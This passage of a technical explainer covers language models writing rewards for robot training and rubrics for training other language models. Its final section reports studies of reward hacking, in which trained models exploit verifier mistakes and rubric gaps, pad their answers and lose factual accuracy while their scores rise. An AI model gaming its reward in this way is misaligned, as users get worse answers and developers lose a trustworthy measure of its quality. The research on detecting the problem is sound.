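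To design rewards, the main agent runs several agents in parallel, each with its own version of the code and its own folder so they can't overwrite each other's files. It then compares the results, including videos of the trained policies, and decides what to try next. After each round it writes short notes on the results, such as which reward terms worked or which physical settings made the robot unstable. HARBOR labels these notes by simulator, task and algorithm so that later runs can retrieve the relevant ones. When the system designed the reward for its hardest task a second time, the notes cut the work from 4 hours to 30 minutes, though this is a favourable test of memory because the notes came from the same task.

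Most of the gates check that the parts work together, not that the reward encourages the right behavior. For example, Eureka's printed code includes a penalty that fades as an object spins faster, and this penalty would pass a test of whether the terms add up. Code that runs may also fail to train a working policy. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which the coding tool Claude Code wrote complete training environments. On three of the tasks, its code ran without errors in 9 of 10 attempts, but none of those attempts produced a successful policy.

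Even so, the gates helped in a test on a simple cube-pushing task. HARBOR completed the reward stage in 9 of 10 runs with the gates and in 6 of 10 without. Without them, the system also missed a fault that left its videos with no frames while the program reported success.

### HARBOR's results on real robots

Li, Jin and colleagues gave HARBOR four tasks in each of four simulators: stacking three cubes, putting a cube in a drawer and closing it, lifting a box with two arms, and grasping an object with a many-jointed hand. Each cell of the table gives the success rate in simulation, then the number of successes in 10 trials on a real robot. Eureka and REvolve wrote rewards only for the IsaacLab simulator, and nobody tested those rewards on a real robot.

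| Task | Eureka, IsaacLab | REvolve, IsaacLab | HARBOR, IsaacLab | HARBOR, ManiSkill | HARBOR, Genesis | HARBOR, MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.885; 5 | 0.936; 6 | 0.935; 6 | 0.221; 1 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.0 | 0.363 | 0.939; 6 | 0.648; 4 | 0.781; 4 | 0.122; 0 |
| Lift box | 0.997 | 0.932 | 1.0; 8 | 1.0; 8 | 0.944; 8 | 1.0; 2 |
| Grasp object | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.967; 9 | 0.932; 7 | 0.970; 7 | 0.0; 0 |

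Policies trained in IsaacLab succeeded 95% of the time in simulation, averaged over the four tasks, and 70% of the time on real robots. With only ten trials per task, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%, so the results can't show whether training in ManiSkill or IsaacLab works better for stacking. They do show that policies trained on model-written rewards can do fairly complicated manipulation on real hardware. The real-robot trials included no policy trained on a human-written reward, so they leave open whether model-written rewards transfer better than human ones.

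MJLab was the clear failure, with 3 successes in 40 real trials. The policies for three of the tasks already performed poorly in simulation. Li, Jin and colleagues conclude from the logs that HARBOR could not find physical settings in MJLab that kept the robot under stable control. The box-lifting policy, however, succeeded every time in simulation but only twice in ten attempts on the robot. Researchers cannot detect a mismatch between the simulator and the robot from the reward or the simulated success rate.

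### Whose idea was the staged reward?

The gap between HARBOR and the older methods is largest on cube stacking, where HARBOR had a success rate of 0.885 and Eureka and REvolve both had 0.0. All three used the same language model, amount of time, task description and code for everything except the reward, so a stronger model doesn't explain the gap.

But the three methods started with different knowledge. HARBOR was given people's advice on how to design rewards, and Li, Jin and colleagues credit that advice for the result. The advice led HARBOR to a staged reward, in which the terms for the second cube switch on only after the first cube is in place. Eureka and REvolve had to find this structure without the advice, and neither did. For the drawer task, the researchers instead credit feedback on how the robot behaved. HARBOR and REvolve detected that the robot was not lifting the cube high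 enough and was hitting the drawer, while Eureka made no further progress.

A direct test of the advice would give it to Eureka as well, or withhold it from HARBOR, on the stacking task. The closest available test used the much easier cube-pushing task. Removing HARBOR's templates, reference material and human advice together cut success at the reward stage from 9 runs in 10 to 2 in 10. An ordinary agent with none of HARBOR's structure succeeded in 3 in 10. The test doesn't separate the effect of the human advice from that of the templates and reference files, but some form of prepared knowledge clearly mattered more than the gates or the parallel trials.

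A second version of this test, with the smaller model Claude Sonnet, is weak evidence for the pattern it appears to confirm. Its times, token counts and costs are always the Opus figures multiplied by 1.15, 1.3 and 0.32 respectively, apart from rounding. Separate measurements are unlikely to differ by such constant ratios, so the Sonnet figures seem to have been projected from the Opus results rather than measured.

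The stacking result is therefore good evidence that a language model can apply general engineering advice to a new task, and adapt it to several simulators, without a person writing the reward. It is not evidence that the model would have thought of staging by itself. That may matter little to a company that wants to reuse what its experienced engineers know, but it matters more for new kinds of task where no such advice exists. Li, Jin and colleagues say HARBOR may fail outright on those.

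### Rewards for a style of movement

Success is easy to define when the goal is a cube in a drawer, but harder to define when the user cares how the robot moves. Li, Luo and colleagues cite the BIRD benchmark, in which 9 of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling scored above 75% of a reference reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

The system in *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) takes a description such as "walk forward with a trot gait". In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. A reward for forward motion alone could produce a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones.

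ROOT trains a policy on each candidate reward and has a video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, describe how the resulting motion differs from the request. It stores every attempt in a tree, with its code, its measurements and the lessons drawn from it. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plan the next attempt. One proposes a change, one criticises the proposal, and one makes the final plan. At the end, the system picks the policy whose recorded description best matches the request, so a model's judgement of the behaviour replaces *F*.

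Without the stored history, the average score on three unusual gaits fell from 51% to 11% on measures of correct leg coordination calculated separately from the rewards. Compared with five other methods, ROOT had the best task score on three of seven simulated tasks and the second best on the other four. People comparing videos preferred its gaits 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the gait, with almost no preference at the low end.

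A model that judges movement can give poor movement a high score. After the search, a separate panel of three video models gave a competing method's trot 3.94 out of 5, but the same trot scored 0% on a measure that combines survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. ROOT's search also relies on a video model, although its records include measured speed and survival, which should help catch some of these mistakes.

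Sadikoglu and colleagues tested only the trot on a physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2. They ran seven or eight trials for each of three controllers: ROOT's policy, the manufacturer's own controller, and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. ROOT's policy kept the diagonal pattern and had the most regular rhythm of the three, but the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the legs in each diagonal pair simultaneously. All seven measures describe gait quality, and none counts falls or operator interventions.

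The trot was also one of the tasks on which the writer model had less freedom. The prompt for the training simulator required terms for body orientation, body height, time with the feet in the air, sideways spacing of the feet, and the timing of foot contacts, which nearly defines a trot. ROOT still had to write the formulas and find weights that worked, but people had chosen much of what the reward would measure.

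### What people supplied

The three systems automate different parts of the work, and people filled in the rest.

| | DrEureka, running | HARBOR | ROOT, trot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | Target speed, posture and smoothness | Robot and object files, order of the steps | Which legs move together |
| Test of success | A formula for speed | A condition in words, such as the cube staying in a largely closed drawer | Left to a model during the search; human-written measures afterwards |
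| Content of the reward | Most terms, through the safety instruction | Templates and general advice | Five required terms |
| Match to real physics | The list of properties to vary and the values to try | Recordings of real robot movements, feedback on the ranges | Ranges for friction and body mass, fixed outside the reward search |
| Running the robot | An existing controller, real tests of all 16 sets of ranges | Cameras, object tracking and robot interfaces | Speed limits, an operator ready to intervene |

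People wrote HARBOR's success conditions in ordinary words, and its task agent wrote the code for the goal and for when an attempt ends. A misreading by the agent could affect both the training and the simulated success rate, so the trials on real robots are the more independent check.

HARBOR uses the recordings of real movements to adjust the simulator until simulated motion resembles real motion. Reward writing cannot replace this step. Li, Jin and colleagues did not run the real-robot tests without the recordings, so how much the recordings contributed to the results is unknown.

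### Models that control the robot directly

Several other robot demonstrations from 2026 also depend on language models but involve no model-written reward. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the approaches by what runs on the robot. With Eureka and its successors, the language model's code shapes the training, and a neural network then runs the robot. In a second group, the language model's code runs the robot. The third group, vision-language-action models, consists of neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

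*HuGo* (2026) belongs to the second group. A language model writes a program that gives commands to a humanoid's existing movement controller, without training a new policy for each task. One program succeeded only 20% of the time when it was moved from simulation to the real robot, and three rounds of revision on the hardware raised that to 90%. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and revised programs in simulation, and a physical Unitree G1 humanoid then used them to close drawers and refrigerator doors.

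RoboCoach, another system that Li, Luo and colleagues describe, comes closer to reward writing because its agent edits the code that trains a policy. Its policies averaged 68% success on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies with a matched budget. But in the run they describe, the agent changed the network size, the training data and the learning schedule, so the result is weak evidence of how well models write objectives.

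A revised direct program can run on the robot at once, whereas a revised reward requires new training. But direct programs are limited to movements that the robot's existing commands can express. Li, Luo and colleagues give the example of pouring coffee steadily from a pot. If no combination of commands produces a steady pour, the robot has to learn the movement, and a reward is one way to teach it.

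## How language models write rubrics for training other language models

Some language model tasks have as clear a test of success as the robot tasks. A program can compare a maths answer with an answer key or run code against test cases. But most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and two good replies to the same question may differ in almost every sentence.

Developers have mainly filled this gap with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reward models need many comparisons and tend to overfit to surface features such as length. A language model can also rate each answer from 1 to 10, but a score of 6 doesn't show what the answer lacked. A rubric splits the judgement into criteria that a verifier can check one by one, and an answer key is a rubric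 with a single criterion.

### From the prompt to the policy update

Rubric training has six steps, though not every system includes the third:

1. Developers collect prompts and, where they can, a reference answer to each, written by an expert or a stronger model.
2. The writer model reads the prompt and the reference answer and drafts criteria with weights.
3. A program or another model filters the drafts, for example by discarding rubrics that prefer an answer known to be worse.
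4. The trained system writes several responses to the prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and the verifier decides which criteria each response meets.
5. A formula, or sometimes the verifier itself, combines the verdicts into one score per response.
6. The learning algorithm makes the responses that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first. The writer model drafted seven criteria from this answer. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents are worth 5 points each, explaining why the correction should be partial is worth 4, and interpreting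 the patient's base deficit is worth 2. If the reference dose were wrong, the rubric would still award 5 points for recommending it.

For the fourth step, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a separate call to the verifier for each criterion, because when a model marks all the criteria at once, its judgment of one quality may affect its verdict on another. Verifiers still make many mistakes. On answers to college chemistry questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% when given five marked examples. When two different models checked research reports against 931 criteria, they gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Random errors partly average out over a long rubric, but systematic errors do not, and the trained system can learn to exploit them.

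### The rubric score

Most rubrics list faults as well as merits, and give the faults negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles these by giving credit for every fault that a response avoids:

score = (weights of merits present + absolute weights of faults absent) / (sum of all absolute weights)

In a rubric with weights of 5, 3 and −2, the criterion with the negative weight describes a fault. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If it commits the fault, it scores 5/10 = 0.5.

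HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses a different formula. It subtracts the weight of each fault from the points earned and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. The same two responses then score 5/8 = 0.625 and (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. If *s* is the HealthBench score, *P* the sum of the positive weights and *N* the sum of the absolute negative weights, the first formula gives (*Ps* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*). For a given rubric, this rises linearly with *s*, so both formulas rank responses identically. The most common learning algorithm in this work, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the difference between the formulas. The choice still matters when comparing results across papers, because the first formula gives higher scores. It can also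 matter if the program sets negative scores to zero, as Autorubric does, because a response with no merits then loses nothing by adding a fault.

Both formulas also work only if the writer model gives negative points to descriptions of bad behaviour. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) prints a rubric that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, wrote without examples for a case involving a woman in labour at a rural health post. Its five positive criteria are worth 17 points. Its five negative criteria, worth −17, all describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". A verifier that took the wording literally would give a perfect reply 17 − 17 = 0 points. The model probably made the same mistake in other rubrics. Across 300 HealthBench questions, replies written by physicians averaged −0.035 under the model's unaided rubrics and 0.366 under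 the physicians' own. The average was 0.397 under the rubrics the model wrote after it was given some physician-written ones.

Gunjal and colleagues' printed examples have a similar problem. During training, the researchers give pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, which assumes that the criterion describes avoiding the mistake. But the pitfall in the acidosis rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a verifier that reads it literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. A verifier that also sees the label "pitfall" may still score the answer as intended.

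### Criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the reference answer helps by training Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different training signals. They then tested each version on 1,000 other prompts, using the physicians' criteria to grade its answers.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
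| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating gained about 8 points, as did replacing the rating with a rubric. Doing both gained 12. The model-written rubrics' lead over the human-written ones is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the result suggests that a model given a good answer can write criteria that work about as well for training as an expert's.

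In all three rubric rows, the verifier read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted formula. This worked better than the formula in the main experiments, although it doesn't show how the verifier balanced the criteria against each other. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights may matter less than expected. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at anticipating the mistakes another model will make. Pitfalls worded the wrong way round could be another reason.

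A reference answer can also contain too little information to support a full rubric. For one chemistry question, the reference answer was a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only 5 of the rubric's 24 positive points are for that fact. The writer model based the rest on the question and its own knowledge, including 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a misspelling of emulsifiers that it copied from the question.

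### Criteria from better and worse answers

Another way to ground a rubric is to show the writer model two answers, tell it which is better, and ask for criteria that explain why. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had the model write *hard rules*, which the prompt states outright, and *principles*, such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. The model then judged the same pair again using its own rubric, and a program discarded the rubric if the verdict was wrong. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same test.

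In one example, the task was to write a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reward models without rubrics chose the longer, more detailed answer, which broke the limit. The OpenRubrics judge, whose rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the shorter one.

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and another to judge answers with them. The two models together picked the better answer 70.1% of the time over a range of benchmarks, 8.4 percentage points more than the best existing judge of similar size. The advantage was smaller when the researchers used the judge to train a chatbot. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on HealthBench rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 using the best competing reward model.

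These rubrics can be no better than the preferences they explain. The rubrics behind the HealthBench result came from the science and medicine questions, for which two existing reward models had decided which answer was better. The rubric writer was therefore explaining those models' preferences, and the consistency filter would have discarded a rubric that corrected them.

### Making the criteria harder

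Criteria that distinguish a good answer from a bad one may not distinguish an excellent answer from a good one. To address this, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built about 110,000 rubrics in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the question, a sample response and a list of principles for good criteria. The second stage merges drafts from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reduce the effect of any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, a rubric containing "Is the code correct?" might gain a criterion about handling edge cases efficiently. The finished medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each.

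Li, Zhao and colleagues used the rubrics first to select good answers for Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate, and then as rewards. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3. Alibaba's chat version of the same model scored 46.7, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, from 2025, scored 67.2. The rubric-trained model was still well behind GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 58.5 against GPT-5's 85.7. Rubric training seems to have taught the model what a thorough answer to a health question contains, which is what HealthBench measures.

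A better test of the rubrics themselves compared two sets written for the same questions and used to train the same model. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with Gunjal and colleagues' original medical rubrics, and 62.1 when trained with rubrics that Li, Zhao and colleagues generated. Some of that gain may come from newer models writing the rubrics, since GPT-4o wrote the originals.

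Rewarding a model for covering a long list of points can make its answers more likely to contain unsupported sentences. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using only such checklists as the reward. Its coverage of the listed points rose from 0.459 to 0.546, and the number of factual sentences per answer more than doubled, but the share of answers with no unsupported sentence fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. With a reward that gave 50% of its weight to factual support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to a comparison with an earlier answer, that share was 27.3% and coverage was 0.499.

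### Rubricon: sample, select, add and prune

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (October 2026), in *Rubricon*, test a rubric on real responses while they are still writing it. For each prompt they collect five responses from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). The *strong–weak edge* of a criterion is the share of strong responses that pass it minus the share of weak responses that do. The writer model, also GPT-5.1, then works in three stages:

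- **Generate and select.** It writes five rubrics independently, and a program keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average edge.
- **Add.** It borrows useful criteria from the four rejected drafts and fills in any requirement of the prompt that the rubric lacks. It next writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might let through, and a reviewer that cannot see the rubric lists their faults. It also writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing. These faults and omissions become new criteria.
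- **Prune.** A program removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a model thinks an evasive or weak answer could pass.

The second and third stages then run again on the result.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared the finished rubrics with expert-written ones on four benchmarks. They used each rubric to rank eight responses, most of them from newer models than GPT-5.1, and measured the rank correlation between the two orderings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rubricon averaged 0.428, about 9% higher than the best alternative, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which averaged 0.393. RRD keeps splitting broad criteria into narrower ones. Nearly half of Rubricon's lead comes from one benchmark of 80 consumer tasks, and a correlation of 0.43 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. A single unrefined draft from GPT-5.1 scored 0.359.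 The deliberately bad responses produced the biggest single improvement in the first round of refinement, from 0.362 to 0.388.

OpenRubrics averaged only about 0.17 in this comparison, but it ran on an 8-billion-parameter model that was given just the prompt. The fair comparisons are with RRD and a free-running coding agent, which both used the same writer model and the same information.

For the training test, Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and graded it on 500 others using the physicians' criteria. The model scored 4.5% higher when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with RRD's. The reported differences imply scores of roughly 0.61 before training, 0.70 with RRD and 0.73 with Rubricon. Most of the improvement therefore came with either set of rubrics, and Rubricon's added about three points on a 100-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for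 that difference is 2.1 to 4.3 points, which reflects variation between prompts but not between training runs. Rubricon's advantage held when two other verifiers regraded the same answers.

The strong–weak edge relies on the stronger model's answers being better in every respect the rubric should measure. If strong models are wordier than weak ones, for instance, a sensible criterion against padding would have a negative edge, and the pruning stage would delete that criterion.

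### Why a fixed rubric stops being informative

GRPO turns each response's score *r* into an advantage,

(*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes the response more likely if this is positive. Suppose that in the worked example above, all 16 responses have come to meet the 5-point criterion. It adds 0.5 to every score and 0.5 to the mean, so it has no effect on the update. As the trained system improves, more criteria drop out in this way. The division by the standard deviation then magnifies whatever differences remain, and some of these may be nothing but verifier errors. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, point out that the opposite can happen early in training, when a demanding rubric gives every response a uniformly low score.

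In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. GPT-4.1 drafts a starting rubric for each question from search results, and these criteria apply throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the model's latest responses and adds criteria for new strengths or shared faults. For example, if the model starts copying its sources word for word to improve its citation score, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion against copying. A program deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same, and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation.

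Nobody trains or rewards GPT-4.1 in this system, so only the selection rule favors some of its criteria over others. For a pass-or-fail criterion with pass rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half the responses pass. A trivial criterion that splits the responses evenly (0.5) therefore outranks a serious one that a single response in 16 fails (0.24). The permanent criteria from the search results reduce the effect of such misrankings. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. This training stage also rewarded searching, formatting and citations, so the gain can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

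In EvoRubrics, the rubric writer learns too. Ding and colleagues attach two small sets of trainable weights to one base model, one for answering and one for writing rubrics, and update both at every step. The answering model's reward is its average score over several fresh rubrics. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives to the current answers.
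- **Diversity:** how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- **Alignment:** how similar a judge model finds its rubric to the physicians' rubric for the same question.
- **Constructiveness:** how much an answer's score on the physicians' rubric rises after the answering model revises it to suit the new rubric.

The last two parts need rubrics that people have already written. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without human-written rubrics, in which constructiveness means improvement on the writer's own rubric. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the hard part of HealthBench, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, and on FollowBench, which measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in a prompt.

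| Training | HealthBench Hard | Medical questions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physician rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the system kept most of its gain on the benchmark it had trained for but scored well below the untrained model on the other two. Apparently, a rubric-writing model rewarded for telling answers apart can find criteria that work in one setting, but it needs an outside standard to keep them generally useful. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard shrank from about 9 points to 4.

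Even a rubric writer with no training of its own did better than the fixed physician rubrics. Ding and colleagues think this is because the answering model learns more easily from rubrics written by the same base model. The framework in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason. It treats general principles, such as a constitution, as a probability distribution over possible criteria, which narrows once the system sees a particular prompt. Ideally, the reward would be an average over all the rubrics plausible for that prompt. Most systems draw one rubric and keep it, so the trained system can overfit to its quirks. EvoRubrics averages over several new rubrics at every step. Shan and Shao also warn that updating the rubrics and the trained system together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift.

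### Where experts still write better criteria

Experts are better at writing criteria for the details of a particular case. For the woman in labour at the rural health post, physicians wrote that if the umbilical cord slips out first, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back. They deducted 10 points from answers that recommended manoeuvres a person in labour cannot perform on herself. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote unaided required "specific red flags" and "clear, actionable steps", which are sensible but would suit almost any emergency.

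Dhole and Agichtein found that when the model first read physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the rank correlation between scores under its rubrics and scores under the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Its rubrics became more specific but also more repetitive, often counting the same point twice by rewarding a piece of advice and separately penalising its absence. Larger models write better rubrics than Qwen3-14B, but even Rubricon's rubrics, written by GPT-5.1, reached a correlation of only 0.39 with the physicians' on HealthBench.

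Results from Gunjal and colleagues and from Ding and colleagues show that expert criteria do not always make the best training signal. But those experiments also used physicians' criteria to judge which trained model was better, much as the Eureka experiments used a human-written success test to judge robots. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and edit generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

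## How trained models exploit model-written rubrics

A response can score higher on a rubric than it deserves because the verifier makes a mistake or because the rubric has a gap. On the rubric with weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that missed the second criterion scored 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits that criterion, the score rises to (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0, the score of a perfect response. The rubric was sound, and a more careful verifier would have given the response 0.7.

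A more careful verifier cannot fix a gap in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for repairing rubrics before training, gives a simple example. A model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia meets every criterion, so a verifier that applies the rubric correctly gives it full marks.

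Training can turn either kind of error into a habit, because it reinforces high-scoring responses even when they owe their score to an error.

### False credits from the verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, the large model-written collection. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other training settings the same. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the responses. On responses from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria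 and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

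For example, if the new credits are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points of them, the rate is 65%.

With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

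The rise in the rate is more informative than its starting level, because the rate would be above zero even for a model that had learned nothing. An inconsistent verifier will credit some criteria that it rejected 25 steps earlier even if the responses are no better, and many of those credits will be wrong.

The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had graded, the strong verifier and each panel member scored around 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with the experts, while the weak verifier scored about 75. The difference between the two verifiers therefore looks real, but some of the remaining exploitation with the strong verifier may reflect the panel's errors.

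The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort by cause. Three causes covered them in fairly equal shares. In the case of the man with acidosis, they might look like this:

- Partly met criteria (36.0%). The criterion requires the patient's weight, pH and bicarbonate level, and the verifier accepts an answer that uses only the weight.
- Unstated content (34.6%). The criterion requires the reason for giving only part of the full dose, and the verifier accepts an answer that recommends the smaller dose without explaining it.
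- Loose matching (29.4%). The criterion requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents, and the verifier accepts general advice to dose cautiously.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. About a third of all false credits came from criteria that combined two requirements when the response met only one. The writer model could have split these criteria in two, so it has some influence even over the verifier's mistakes. Grading each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* recommends, changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

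The false credits also affected performance on HealthBench. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The model lost 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as 25%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

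### Detecting when to stop

A developer using a cheap verifier would like to stop training at the peak, but having three frontier models regrade everything is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, a cheaper signal that needs only the trained model.

At each checkpoint, the model sees the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers. The researchers then measure how probable the model finds each of these answers when it sees only the prompt, and how probable when it also sees the rubric. The gap is

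Δ = average of [ log *p*(answer | prompt) − log *p*(answer | prompt and rubric) ],

where each log-probability is an average per token (a word or part of a word). If an answer averages −1.4 per token without the rubric and −0.9 with it, its gap is −0.5. As the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it, Δ moves toward zero.

This works because the model is good at following a rubric it can see. Before training, the panel scored the model's answers to the medical prompts 0.75 when the model saw the rubric and 0.25 when it did not. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak verifier it did not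 reveal that training had gone on too long.

However, Δ measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is flawed. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Δ was still improving at the end of training, even though the model's answers had by then become worse in ways the rubric did not measure.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. This result matters more than the false credits do for deciding who should write the objective. A developer can reduce false credits by using a better verifier, but the verifier in this run was already strong, and the model was still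 trained toward a flawed objective.

The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The HealthBench columns are for the same model on a different set of medical prompts.

| Quality | Medical prompts, original | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
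| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The judges without the rubric had other instructions that favoured the original model. They had to rate conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different wording might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. But all three judges also rated the trained model's answers as less factually correct, which is harder to explain by a preference for short answers.

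The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

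*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) prints in full a RubricHub rubric that shows how a rubric can reward padding. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury, and one sentence would answer it. Some of the rubric's 16 criteria require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of two technical names for the injury. Two others require a brief answer that keeps to the age range, but a model can ignore them and still collect most of the points.

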